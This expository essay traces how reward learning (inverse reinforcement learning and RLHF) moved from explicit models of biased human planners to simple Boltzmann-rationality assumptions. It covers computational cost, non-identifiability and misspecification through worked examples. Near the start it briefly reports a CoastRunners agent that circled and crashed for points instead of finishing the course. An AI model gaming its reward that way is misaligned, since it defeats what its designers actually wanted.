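# How scalable reward learning replaced explicit models of human planning with simple rationality assumptions

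## What a reward learner must assume about people

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that aims to infer what a person wants from their actions, or from which of two things they prefer. It produces a reward function, a rule that scores states of the world, actions or whole pieces of work by how much the person wants them. Engineers can then train a system to score well on that rule. They could instead write the rule by hand, but this often goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program for the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course, because a bug gave it more points for crashing round in circles.

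Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots, infers it from people's judgements of a system's outputs, then trains the system by trial and error to score well. Both need some assumption about how people's wants lead to behaviour. Around 2015 a few researchers spelled out that assumption in detail by simulating a planner with human failings such as temptation and false belief. The methods that grew to large scale between 2016 and 2022 assumed much less: that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random error. There are two main explanations for the change. Simulating planners may have required too much computation. Or the elaborate models may have been attempts at something impossible, because observing behaviour is not enough to separate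 a person's biases from their wants.

### Behaviour as the output of a planner

Suppose Alice leaves work hungry. A corner is one block away, and from there a doughnut shop is one more block and a vegetarian café is two. (The café and doughnuts come from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), which used a small grid of streets.) Each place where Alice can stand is a state, and each block she walks is an action. Her reward function gives −1 for every block, +6 for a meal at the café and +4 for a doughnut. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Going to the café returns 6 − 3 = 3, and going for a doughnut returns 4 − 2 = 2. Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which is unnecessary for a walk this short.

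A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, including states Alice never reaches. The planner, p, is the procedure that turns a reward function, R, and a picture of the world into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as p(R) = π. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) makes the picture of the world an explicit second input, w, so that π = p(w, R) in the same notation. R describes only what Alice wants, so any skill or weakness in how she pursues it belongs to p. A reward learner must infer R from π, or more often from a few samples of it, and cannot do so without assuming something about p.

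A system that only has to copy Alice needs to learn only π. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that imitation does not require the inferred reward to match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps with the copying. But a system that is supposed to do better than Alice by her own standards has to know which of her steps were mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a 2015 essay: "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

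Three assumptions about the planner recur in this literature. The strictest is that the planner is optimal, meaning it always takes an action with the highest long-run value. This assumption is brittle because a single trip to the doughnut shop rules out every reward function under which the café is the better choice. A Boltzmann-rational planner can make mistakes. It may take any action, with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so better actions are more likely. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which derives this rule from a set of axioms, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

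An explicitly biased planner errs in a particular direction. Evans and colleagues simulated agents with false beliefs and agents that discount the future hyperbolically, for whom a nearby doughnut can outweigh a better meal further away. These agents computed values distorted by their biases, then chose actions noisily using the Boltzmann rule. The biased planner therefore adds a model of systematic error to Boltzmann rationality.

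### Two models under one name

"Boltzmann rationality" refers to two models that require very different amounts of computation. In both, the rationality parameter β sets how reliably the chooser picks the better option.

One model concerns single actions:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run value of the action, which is the reward it brings now plus the best expected return afterwards. When Alice stands at the corner, turning towards the café has a Q-value of 6 − 2 = 4 and turning towards the doughnuts 4 − 1 = 3. Calculating these values requires planning, because one must know the best way to continue from wherever the action leads. This is quick with two shops, but Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states. On a map that large, a small change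 in the penalty for a left turn can alter the value of actions many streets away. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the action form. They noted that scoring a candidate reward function requires its optimal Q-values, and called this "an expensive operation".

The other model concerns finished trajectories:

P(trajectory ξ) ∝ exp(β · return of ξ)

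In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They assumed that the chance of preferring a clip depends exponentially on the predicted reward added up over its length. Given a candidate reward function, a reward learner can compute this sum without working out what the best move in the clip would have been.

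The amount of computation saved depends on the options the person is choosing from, because the formula's denominator sums over all of them. Direct addition is enough only when the options are few and explicit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes every kind of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, which differs by the kind of feedback. In a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, it implicitly contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues, who used the trajectory form of the formula for demonstrations, replaced enumeration with a recursion that works backwards from the end states, much as a planning algorithm does.

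The two models also make different predictions. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes between two points, where the first step either commits the traveler to one route or leaves the other two open. The trajectory form gives each route a third of the traffic. The action form gives the first route 50% and the other two 25% each, because it splits the probability at every junction. The difference disappears when a choice has no later consequences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) puts the option's reward in the exponent for such choices, and the Q-value for choices that do have consequences. That probably helps explain why the two models still share one name.

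Adding up rewards ignores whatever happens after a clip ends, so a car speeding towards a wall isn't penalized if the clip stops before the crash. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Calculating regret requires optimal values, so the learner needs planning again. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that regret fits human preferences better, but still describes the summed version as appealing, partly because learning a reward function with it is simpler.

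### A bias that passes for a preference

For a choice between two finished options, A and B, the trajectory form reduces to one line:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (return of A − return of B)))

If the café is A, with a return of 3, and the doughnuts are B, with a return of 2, Alice ends up at the café 73% of the time when β = 1 and 98% of the time when β = 4. At β = 0 she chooses each option half the time, and as β grows without limit she becomes an optimal planner. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for someone who settles for an option that is good enough on average. The larger the shortfall the person tolerates, the lower the β. The probabilities depend only on the product of β and the gap in returns, so doubling every reward while halving β leaves them unchanged. For this reason, Knox and colleagues mostly leave β out.

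Suppose Alice still prefers the café to the doughnuts but gives in at the corner 70% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 solves for the difference in returns that gives P(A) = 0.3, which is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. It infers that the café is worth 0.85 less to her than the doughnuts, when it is actually worth 1 more. More observations of the same behavior would increase the learner's confidence in this wrong estimate.

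No positive β corrects the sign of the inferred gap, which is −0.21 with β = 4 and −1.69 with β = 0.5. The formula cannot represent someone who picks the worse of two options more than half the time. Adding randomness to the model makes the inference slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, to allow for errors that persist however large the gap is. Under the same assumption, 5 of every 100 of Alice's evenings count as accidental visits to the café. Her deliberate choices then favour the café only 28% of the time, and the inferred gap widens to −0.96.

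The error arises because a bias shifts choices in one direction, whereas noise scatters them around a preference. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that RLHF still typically treats β as a constant, and so treats every departure from the person's true reward as uniform noise. A model can make this error and still predict behavior accurately. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to stop. A model can predict each cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

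A learner that allows for temptation can do better. In one example, an agent chooses the doughnut shop in two episodes out of three. A model without time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts, while a model that includes it gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. The result is encouraging, but 0.59 is not far above 0.5. It also depends on the modellers' assumptions as well as the data, since it changes with the prior probability they assign to the agent being merely very noisy.

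### Three different obstacles

Biased planner models could have run into trouble in three ways, and each would have left a different trail.

The most mundane explanation is the amount of computation required. Many IRL methods repeat a computation, called an inner loop, for every candidate reward function. If that computation is a full planning problem, a learner that tries 10,000 candidates solves 10,000 planning problems. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) describes many IRL algorithms as extremely computationally demanding for this reason, and *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) makes the same criticism. If computation drove the change, researchers should have dropped methods roughly in order of the size of their inner loops, and should have done so when they moved from small grids to robots, video games and language. Models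 of biased planners should have survived on small problems and should reappear wherever someone finds a fast approximation to planning.

Non-identifiability means that several reward functions fit all possible data equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot decide between them. Some non-identifiability is harmless. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what Alice should do. The damaging kind comes from not knowing the planner. Someone who maximises R behaves exactly like someone who minimises −R, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. This problem should stop attempts to learn the planner and the reward together, even in a toy world with unlimited computing power. It should not stop methods that fix the planner in advance or use other evidence, such as tasks whose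 rewards the learner already knows. If non-identifiability drove the move to simple rationality assumptions, researchers should have moved away from explicit planning models after the problem was discovered, whatever the size of the task.

Non-identifiability does not, however, predict which assumption the field would adopt. Boltzmann rationality recovers none of the missing information. It only resolves the ambiguity by assumption, and assuming that people are hyperbolic discounters with a fixed discount rate would do the same. Anyone who explains the change by non-identifiability must also explain why the field chose Boltzmann rationality over the alternatives.

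A learner's model of people is misspecified when the true process lies outside the family of models that the learner considers. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people have full knowledge may conclude that the person wanted a walk. Skalse and Abate stress that every model of human behaviour is misspecified to some degree, so the important question is how badly the error distorts the inferred reward. Misspecification seems to be a reason for researchers to prefer richer models of people to Boltzmann rationality.

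A detailed model of the wrong bias may mislead a learner more than a model that treats mistakes as random noise. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. If such errors drove researchers to simpler assumptions, bias models should have done well on simulated agents, whose biases their designers knew, and badly on real people. Researchers might also have been slow to notice the errors, because a wrong model can still predict most behavior. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes the person likes boring tasks predicts 99% of those days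 correctly.

In a 2015 essay, Christiano assumed that the learner has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. He still considered it a wide-open problem to find any reasonable account of what that human wants. This is good evidence that limited computation isn't the only obstacle, but weaker evidence about why researchers changed their methods, since people can abandon an approach because it takes too much computation long before they reach its limits in principle. The unbiased planners are a better test of why methods changed, because the computation an optimal planner requires is a reason to remove it from the inner loop, while doubts about whether bias can be distinguished from reward are not.

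## 2000 to 2016: planners simulated inside the inference

The first reward learners assumed that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. A learner that knows the whole policy can do this without a planner, because the policy already shows where each route leads. Say Alice's policy at the corner is to turn towards the café, although it is one block further than the doughnuts. The extra block costs her 1, so the café must be worth at least 1 more to her. Every choice in the policy adds an inequality of this kind, and Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general form:

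P_π V ≥ P_a V for every action a

V lists the value of each state when Alice follows her policy. P_π contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under that policy, and P_a contains the same probabilities under action a. For a fixed policy, V is linear in the rewards, so linear programming can solve the inequalities efficiently.

Too many reward functions satisfy the inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because nothing Alice does could then be a mistake. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue and suggested preferring the reward function that puts the observed policy furthest ahead of the alternatives. So researchers knew from the first algorithms that behaviour underdetermines the reward even when the planner is known, and they continued the work anyway. If non-identifiability explains the later change of methods, it must be the worse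 kind, where the planner is unknown too.

A learner usually sees only a few journeys, so it needs a planner to work out what someone with a given reward function would have done. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. Its algorithm starts from a random policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then solves the full planning problem for those weights, adds the resulting policy to its list, and repeats until no weights put the expert ahead by more than a small margin.

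Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where 30% of moves sent the agent in a random direction. Every round called an exact planner, and their convergence plot covers 30 rounds. They proved a limit on the number of rounds that depends on the number of features, the discount factor and the tolerance, but not on the number of states. A bigger world still makes the method slower because each round has a bigger planning problem to solve. The method guarantees a policy about as good as the expert's, but it may not find the right reward function.

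### Noise becomes standard

Real demonstrators make mistakes, and methods that look for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives handle this badly. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that often no single reward function meets both conditions when the behaviour is imperfect. By 2008 two groups had replaced the assumption of a flawless demonstrator with that of a noisy one.

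In the action form that Ramachandran and Amir used, β expresses the learner's confidence in the expert. To estimate a probability distribution over reward functions, their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through a grid of candidates. At each step it changes the reward slightly and checks whether the old policy is still the best one. If not, it plans again from the old policy, which usually needs only small corrections. This saves a lot of computation, but the check still covers every action in every state. For a uniform prior and sufficiently small rewards, Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the number of states. As late as 2024, Bajgar, Abate and Gatsis, in *Walking The Values In Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, named the need to plan at every step as a key challenge for Bayesian IRL.

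The demonstrators in Ramachandran and Amir's experiments weren't Boltzmann-rational. One was a reinforcement learner whose training stopped a little early. The other was mildly short-sighted, maximising its reward over a fixed number of future steps that was slightly too small. The noisy model still recovered rewards much better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, so a model of random error can evidently approximate a systematic error when that error is small.

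Ziebart and colleagues derived the trajectory form differently. Many distributions over routes match the demonstrations' average features, such as the average number of left turns per trip. They chose the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond those averages. The exponential rule follows from that choice.

Alice's corner illustrates the fitting procedure. A backward pass gives each state a number, the sum of the exponentiated returns of all continuations, whereas an ordinary planner would keep only the best continuation. With a return of 4 for the café and 3 for the doughnuts, the terms are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e³ ≈ 20.1, so the model gives her a 73% chance of going to the café. A forward pass then computes how often she should visit each place. If she actually goes to the café on 90% of evenings, the gradient for the café's weight is 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17, and the learner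 raises that weight. It then repeats both passes, because the new weight changes the number for every state that leads to the café. The weights stop changing when the two returns differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, which makes the model's probability for the café 90%.

Ziebart and colleagues described each road by 22 features. They had GPS records of about 13,000 trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy, and fitted the model to a fifth of the rest. On 53% of the other 7,403 trips, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route, compared with 50% for the action form. Even for a model with no biases, planning on a city map took enough computation that they considered only a smaller class of reasonably good routes to speed up the fitting.

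They treated chance events, such as an action that sometimes fails, only approximately. In 2010, Ziebart and others introduced a successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, that handled these events more rigorously. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Noisy rationality was the standard assumption well before adversarial imitation or reward models trained on comparisons. In slides for their 2016 paper, Evans and colleagues summarised existing IRL as assuming that a human fits the model "up to random (softmax) errors". Softmax is another name for the Boltzmann rule. The later methods kept this assumption but dropped the simulated planning that had accompanied it.

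### Inverse planning in cognitive science

Meanwhile, psychologists were using the same methods to study how people infer each other's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot crossing a maze of 17 by 9 squares. Three squares were labeled A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each letter was to be the dot's goal.

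The computer model of the viewers plans a route to each possible goal, counting a straight step as 1 and a diagonal step as √2. It assumes the dot is Boltzmann-rational, then uses Bayes' rule to find which goal best explains the path so far. Suppose the dot goes around a wall that has a gap in it. Going through the gap would have been a quicker way to reach B, so B becomes less likely in the model, and the viewers also judged it less likely.

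Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. When the model assumed a single fixed goal, its predictions correlated with the viewers' ratings at 0.82. Allowing the goal to change along the way raised the correlation to 0.97. A crude rule based only on the dot's latest move did nearly as well, at 0.96, so most of these mazes were a weak test of whether people invert a planner. The third experiment was a harder test, in which 23 people watched complete journeys and predicted the route from a new starting point. A planner that allowed for intermediate stops reached a correlation of 0.96, while a version of the crude rule extended to this task reached 0.54.

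The model with one fixed goal worked best at β = 0.5, which is very noisy, because it could explain a detour only as error. Once the goal could change, the best value was β = 2. So the simpler model had treated some changes of goal as noise. A low β may therefore reflect the modeller's assumptions as much as the person's behaviour.

In this study, Baker and colleagues added structure to the goals, kept the planner approximately rational, and assumed the dot could see the whole maze. They also wanted to infer beliefs, but noted that optimal planning is computationally intractable for an agent unsure about the state of the world, so they expected to need approximations.

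### Ignorant, inconsistent agents

Evans and colleagues kept the Bayesian design and added structure to the planner. Their agents could discount the future hyperbolically, hold false beliefs, or both.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward d steps away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Suppose k = 1, each step is one day, and an agent can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. It values the $110 at $55, so it takes the $100. A month earlier, it would have valued $110 in 31 days at $3.44 and $100 in 30 days at $3.23. The agent therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the smaller one when the day arrives.

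The full model has two equations. In this notation, R is the reward and EU the expected utility of an action that lies d steps in the future:

P(action a in state s, at delay d) ∝ exp(β · EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. Setting k = 0 gives an unbiased noisy planner. When the agent actually moves, d is always 0, because the action is happening now.

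Everything else depends on how the agent predicts a′. Naive and sophisticated agents are equally impatient, but they predict a′ differently. A naive agent uses the choice rule at delay d + 1, wrongly assuming that its future self will weigh things the way it does today. A sophisticated agent uses the rule at delay 0, which is the rule it will follow when it makes that choice.

Suppose Alice's office is farther back, three blocks from the corner, and walking has no cost. The doughnuts are then four blocks from the office and the café is five. A back street reaches the café in six blocks without passing the corner. The café is worth 6, the doughnuts are worth 4, and k = 2.

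| Alice's position | Doughnuts | Café via the corner | Café via the back street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 4/9 = 0.44 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 6/13 = 0.46 |
| Corner | 4/3 = 1.33 | 6/5 = 1.20 | not available |

If Alice is naive (and β is high enough for us to ignore noise), she compares the figures in the first row and sets off for the café via the corner. When she gets there, the second row applies and she buys doughnuts. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that the corner route would end in doughnuts, valued at 0.44 from the office, so she takes the back street, valued at 0.46. She would have no reason to take the back street if she wanted only doughnuts or had no problem with temptation.

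These models represent false beliefs as probabilities. For example, an agent might be 90% sure that a noodle shop is open. It plans by averaging over the possibilities and updates its belief with Bayes' rule when it sees the shop. If the shop is closed, the agent may have walked a long way without getting a meal.

The learner observes a path and infers five things about the agent: its rewards, its initial beliefs, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), k and β. Evans and colleagues gave each continuous unknown a limited set of values and enumerated every combination. For each combination, the program works out the agent's plan, calculates how probable that plan makes the observed steps, and multiplies by the prior probability. The answer is exact for the chosen values.

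They wrote the agents in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language. One short function chooses actions, another computes expected utility, and each calls the other. Changing the agent's bias means editing a few lines, and the language's general-purpose inference can then infer the agent's preferences from its actions. An online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, teaches the approach, starting with single decisions and softmax choice. By 2016 it was thus quite easy to write down a biased planner, but running one many times took a lot of computation.

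### What the model inferred, and what people inferred

The paper's map has two identical doughnut shops. One is slightly closer to the agent's starting point, and the other is beside the shortest route to the café. In the first episode, the agent sets off along the café route and then turns into the second doughnut shop. That path is inefficient whichever meal the agent prefers. Under the model, the agent must therefore be either extremely noisy or naive. If it is naive, it must value the café more than the doughnuts, since it set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts on the way.

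This can leave only a narrow range of possible values for the café. If there were a second doughnut shop three blocks from Alice's office, its doughnuts would be worth 4/7 = 0.57 to her as she set out. The café would then have to be worth more than 6.3 for her to walk past that shop, but less than 6.7 for her to give in at the corner. A café worth 6, as in the table, would no longer get her to the corner. Bayesian inference penalises an explanation that works only in such a narrow range, because most values considered plausible beforehand would have produced a different path.

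In the second episode, the agent takes a long route to the café that avoids the tempting shop. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, this suggests that it is either sophisticated or noisy. If the noodle shop on the way is closed and the agent may not have known, it may instead have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The model assigns each explanation a probability, and the noodle explanation is strongest when the agent likes noodles and was confident that the shop was open.

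The estimated probability that the agent prefers the café, 0.59 ± 0.05, comes from combining three episodes. The agent gets doughnuts in two of them and takes a long detour to the café in the other. A model without time inconsistency can only account for the detour as noise, so its predictions of future choices are very uncertain. If the model includes temptation, the detour can be evidence that the agent was protecting itself from its own impatience.

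Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges because they had no agent whose real preferences were known. In the first experiment, 120 people watched two episodes suggesting that the agent liked the café, then saw it either give in or take the detour. They rated several explanations for its behavior, including a taste for variety and a simple preference for doughnuts. The highest-rated explanation was giving in to temptation when the agent gave in, and avoiding temptation when it took the detour.

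The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and allowed for false beliefs. In their own words, 31 people explained one path and 40 explained the other. Their three most common kinds of explanation were also the model's top three. But explanations based on preferences or false beliefs ranked above time inconsistency for both the model and the people. People favoured temptation as the explanation only when they had independent reason to think the agent preferred the café.

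The third experiment showed 50 people the three episodes together, and 54% (27 people) inferred that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority in agreement with the model. However, their reported margin of 7 percentage points is wide enough to include an even split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 independent yes-or-no answers would be about 14. The result is therefore poor evidence that people look past the agent's behaviour and infer a definite preference. It does count against the simple rule that people value most what they choose most, since far fewer judges would have picked the café if they had followed that rule.

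The experiments also don't establish whether the inferences are correct, because the judges and the model could agree and both be wrong about a real person. Evans and colleagues' priorities for further work were more realistic settings and a standard other than human judgement for evaluating the algorithms.

### The cost of the inner loop

Evans and colleagues needed only a few restaurants on a small grid. A hypothetical world with 100 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20 steps shows how the computation grows. If working out the value of one action in one state at one time counts as one update, an ordinary planner needs 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 updates.

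A hyperbolic discounter needs more updates because the value of an action also depends on how far ahead the agent is looking. At time step 10, for instance, Alice may be standing at the corner and choosing now, at delay 0, or she may have imagined that moment from any earlier step, up to ten steps before. Counting from step 0, step t can therefore have any delay from 0 to t. Over 20 steps this makes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 combinations of time and delay, so the planner needs 100 × 4 × 210 = 84,000 updates, which is 10.5 times the ordinary number.

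The learner has to repeat this for every candidate. Five unknown quantities with five possible values each give 5⁵ = 3,125 candidates, so the ordinary planner needs 25 million updates in total and the hyperbolic one about 262 million.

This comparison slightly understates the extra computation the biased model requires. An unbiased learner has no k to estimate, so it needs only four unknowns, 625 candidates and 5 million updates. By that count, modelling the bias multiplies the computation by about 50. Even so, an ordinary computer can do a few hundred million simple calculations in seconds or minutes, so the amount of computation alone would not have stopped anyone from studying hyperbolic discounters in worlds of this size.

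On the Pittsburgh road map, with 900,000 possible turns and trips of 100 steps, one ordinary plan would take 90 million updates. One hyperbolic plan would take about 4.5 billion, because the extra factor grows with the length of the trip. Giving each of the 22 road features five possible values would produce about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ candidates, too many to enumerate even with an unbiased planner. Ziebart and colleagues avoided enumeration by following a gradient, but they still had to repeat the two passes after every change to the weights.

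Planning takes much more computation when the agent's beliefs change as it looks around. The planner must then treat what the agent believes as part of the state, and consider how each possible observation would change it. Suppose there are three shops, and the agent's confidence that each is open can take 11 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each location then has 11³ = 1,331 possible combinations of belief, so the hyperbolic planner's 84,000 updates become about 112 million, and the total for 3,125 candidates becomes about 350 billion. A fourth shop multiplies both figures by 11 again. A fixed false belief adds little computation, because the agent makes an ordinary plan on the wrong map.

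Simple worlds can avoid most of this. If the agent can tell whether a shop is open by looking once, its belief about that shop can take only three values: the initial one, certainly open and certainly closed. Three shops then give 27 combinations instead of 1,331. The restaurant problems suited exact inference partly because the agent had so little to be uncertain about.

In the constructed example, hyperbolic discounting multiplied the computation for each plan by 10.5, while the inner loop multiplied it by 3,125. IRL that modelled no bias also had to run an inner loop, whether it used exact planners, PolicyWalk's repeated checks or Ziebart and colleagues' two passes. Researchers therefore had a strong reason to replace the loop with sampling, as they began to do in 2016, even if they had never considered modelling a bias.

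## 2015 to 2019: can bias and reward be told apart?

Faster computers and better algorithms can make an inner loop practical to run. In the thought experiment described earlier, from his 2015 essay, Christiano asked what would remain of the problem if the learner had unlimited computation and a complete table of human behaviour. He called this the "easy goal inference problem", and expected it to stay very hard even when the person whose goals are being inferred makes fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

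The learner cannot tell when it has found the right answer. Machine learning usually selects the model that predicts best, but a learner with the table already predicts perfectly. Perfect prediction takes it, in Christiano's words, "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", because the table doesn't label the mistakes. He doubted that describing all the ways people fall short of rationality would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He thought cognitive science was more likely to show that the question is badly defined than to answer it.

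He also conceded that a simple error model is roughly right in a narrow domain, where people behave more or less rationally, and that this had been good enough so far. He expected the approach to work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Researchers who worked on driving or robot control could therefore accept the whole essay and still have no reason to give up the Boltzmann rule.

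### Nine days of procrastination

In 2017, Steinhardt and Evans looked at a more ordinary situation, in which the learner sees limited behaviour and its model of the person is slightly wrong. The model may be wrong about what the person can do, knows or is planning. For instance, if it treats an impossible action as one the person could have taken, the learner may infer that they were determined to avoid it.

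In their main example, which is about planning, a different Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A day's work lowers her utility by 1, and waiting doesn't change it. Finishing brings a reward, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. An optimal planner would do the work on the first day or not at all, but Alice does it on the ninth.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay. Suppose k = 1, finishing is worth 2.4 to Alice, the reward arrives the day after the work, and the penalty is small enough to ignore. From today's perspective, working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3. If she is naive, she puts the work off, and the next morning she makes the same calculation. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and she works because 0.2 is better than the zero she would get from not working.

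Steinhardt and Evans tested two Bayesian learners on this behaviour. One assumed that Alice plans optimally apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the possibility that finishing wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finally did the work, it attributed the whole episode to noise, and after nine days of observation its estimate of the reward was roughly back where it had started. The other learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. This was a limited success, because the bias on which it avoided a confident error was one that its designers had already included.

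The usual remedy, choosing the model that predicts best, can make matters worse. In the earlier example of 99 dull days before a goal, a learner that infers the goal correctly but mispredicts two days because of a small mistake about the plan will score worse than one that infers the person enjoys dull work. The second learner's error becomes obvious only when something changes, such as a shortcut to the goal opening up, because it predicts that the person will carry on with the dull task. Steinhardt and Evans point to a precedent in language modelling, where models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted it better than models built on the tree structures of linguistic theory.

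More varied observations would expose that mistake, but they wouldn't help with a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or expects to relapse. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would miss his true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical scenarios, and they class this as a deeper kind of misspecification. It is also close to non-identifiability, because two accounts of what the smoker wants predict the same actions.

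### A planner for every reward function

In December 2017 Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is completely general. A small case is enough to see why. Alice stands at the corner with two possible actions, turning towards the café or towards the doughnuts, and she always turns towards the café. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for café | Reward for doughnuts | What Alice does |
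|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Café |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Café |
| Turns towards the café whatever the reward | Any number | Any number | Café |

In the first row, Alice wants the café and is good at getting what she wants. In the second, she would rather have doughnuts but reliably does the wrong thing. In the third, her behaviour has no connection with what she wants, so we can't infer her preferences from it.

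The general proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, uses the third row. For any policy π, there is a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R, so every reward function is compatible with the behaviour.

Watching Alice in more environments would not help, because the maximiser of R and the minimiser of −R make the same choice in every one. This distinguishes the result from the ambiguities that IRL researchers already knew about. When Alice is known to plan optimally, watching her in more environments can resolve much of the doubt that remains after watching her in only one.

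A system that acts on Alice's behalf can't rule out a large loss by acting cautiously either. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the system picks the café when she wanted doughnuts as much as possible, she gets 2 less reward than under the best choice, the largest possible loss. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that every policy has some reward function under which its expected loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

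The theorem is about behaviour, and there may be other evidence of what a person wants. In one of their examples, a poker player (also called Alice) holds a very strong hand and has to call or fold. She may want money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him take a big pot, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better cards. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If her decision procedure were a readable program, one could check whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. For a human, that would require knowing what the brain's processes represent, which is itself a hard problem.

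### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't eliminate the planner that ignores reward, even though that planner looks contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

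Any planner and reward function that explain a policy can't be much simpler than the policy itself, because one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", is enough to produce the policy from them. But it is easy to build useless explanations that are barely longer than the policy, and so close to the shortest possible. One is a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a planner that always picks the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

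Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number changes the price someone will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is the least secure part of the argument, because any program that reproduces people's behaviour must also encode these effects in some form. The reasonable explanation adds a decision about which effects count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people disagree about this and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, but nobody has shown how many extra bits the decision requires.

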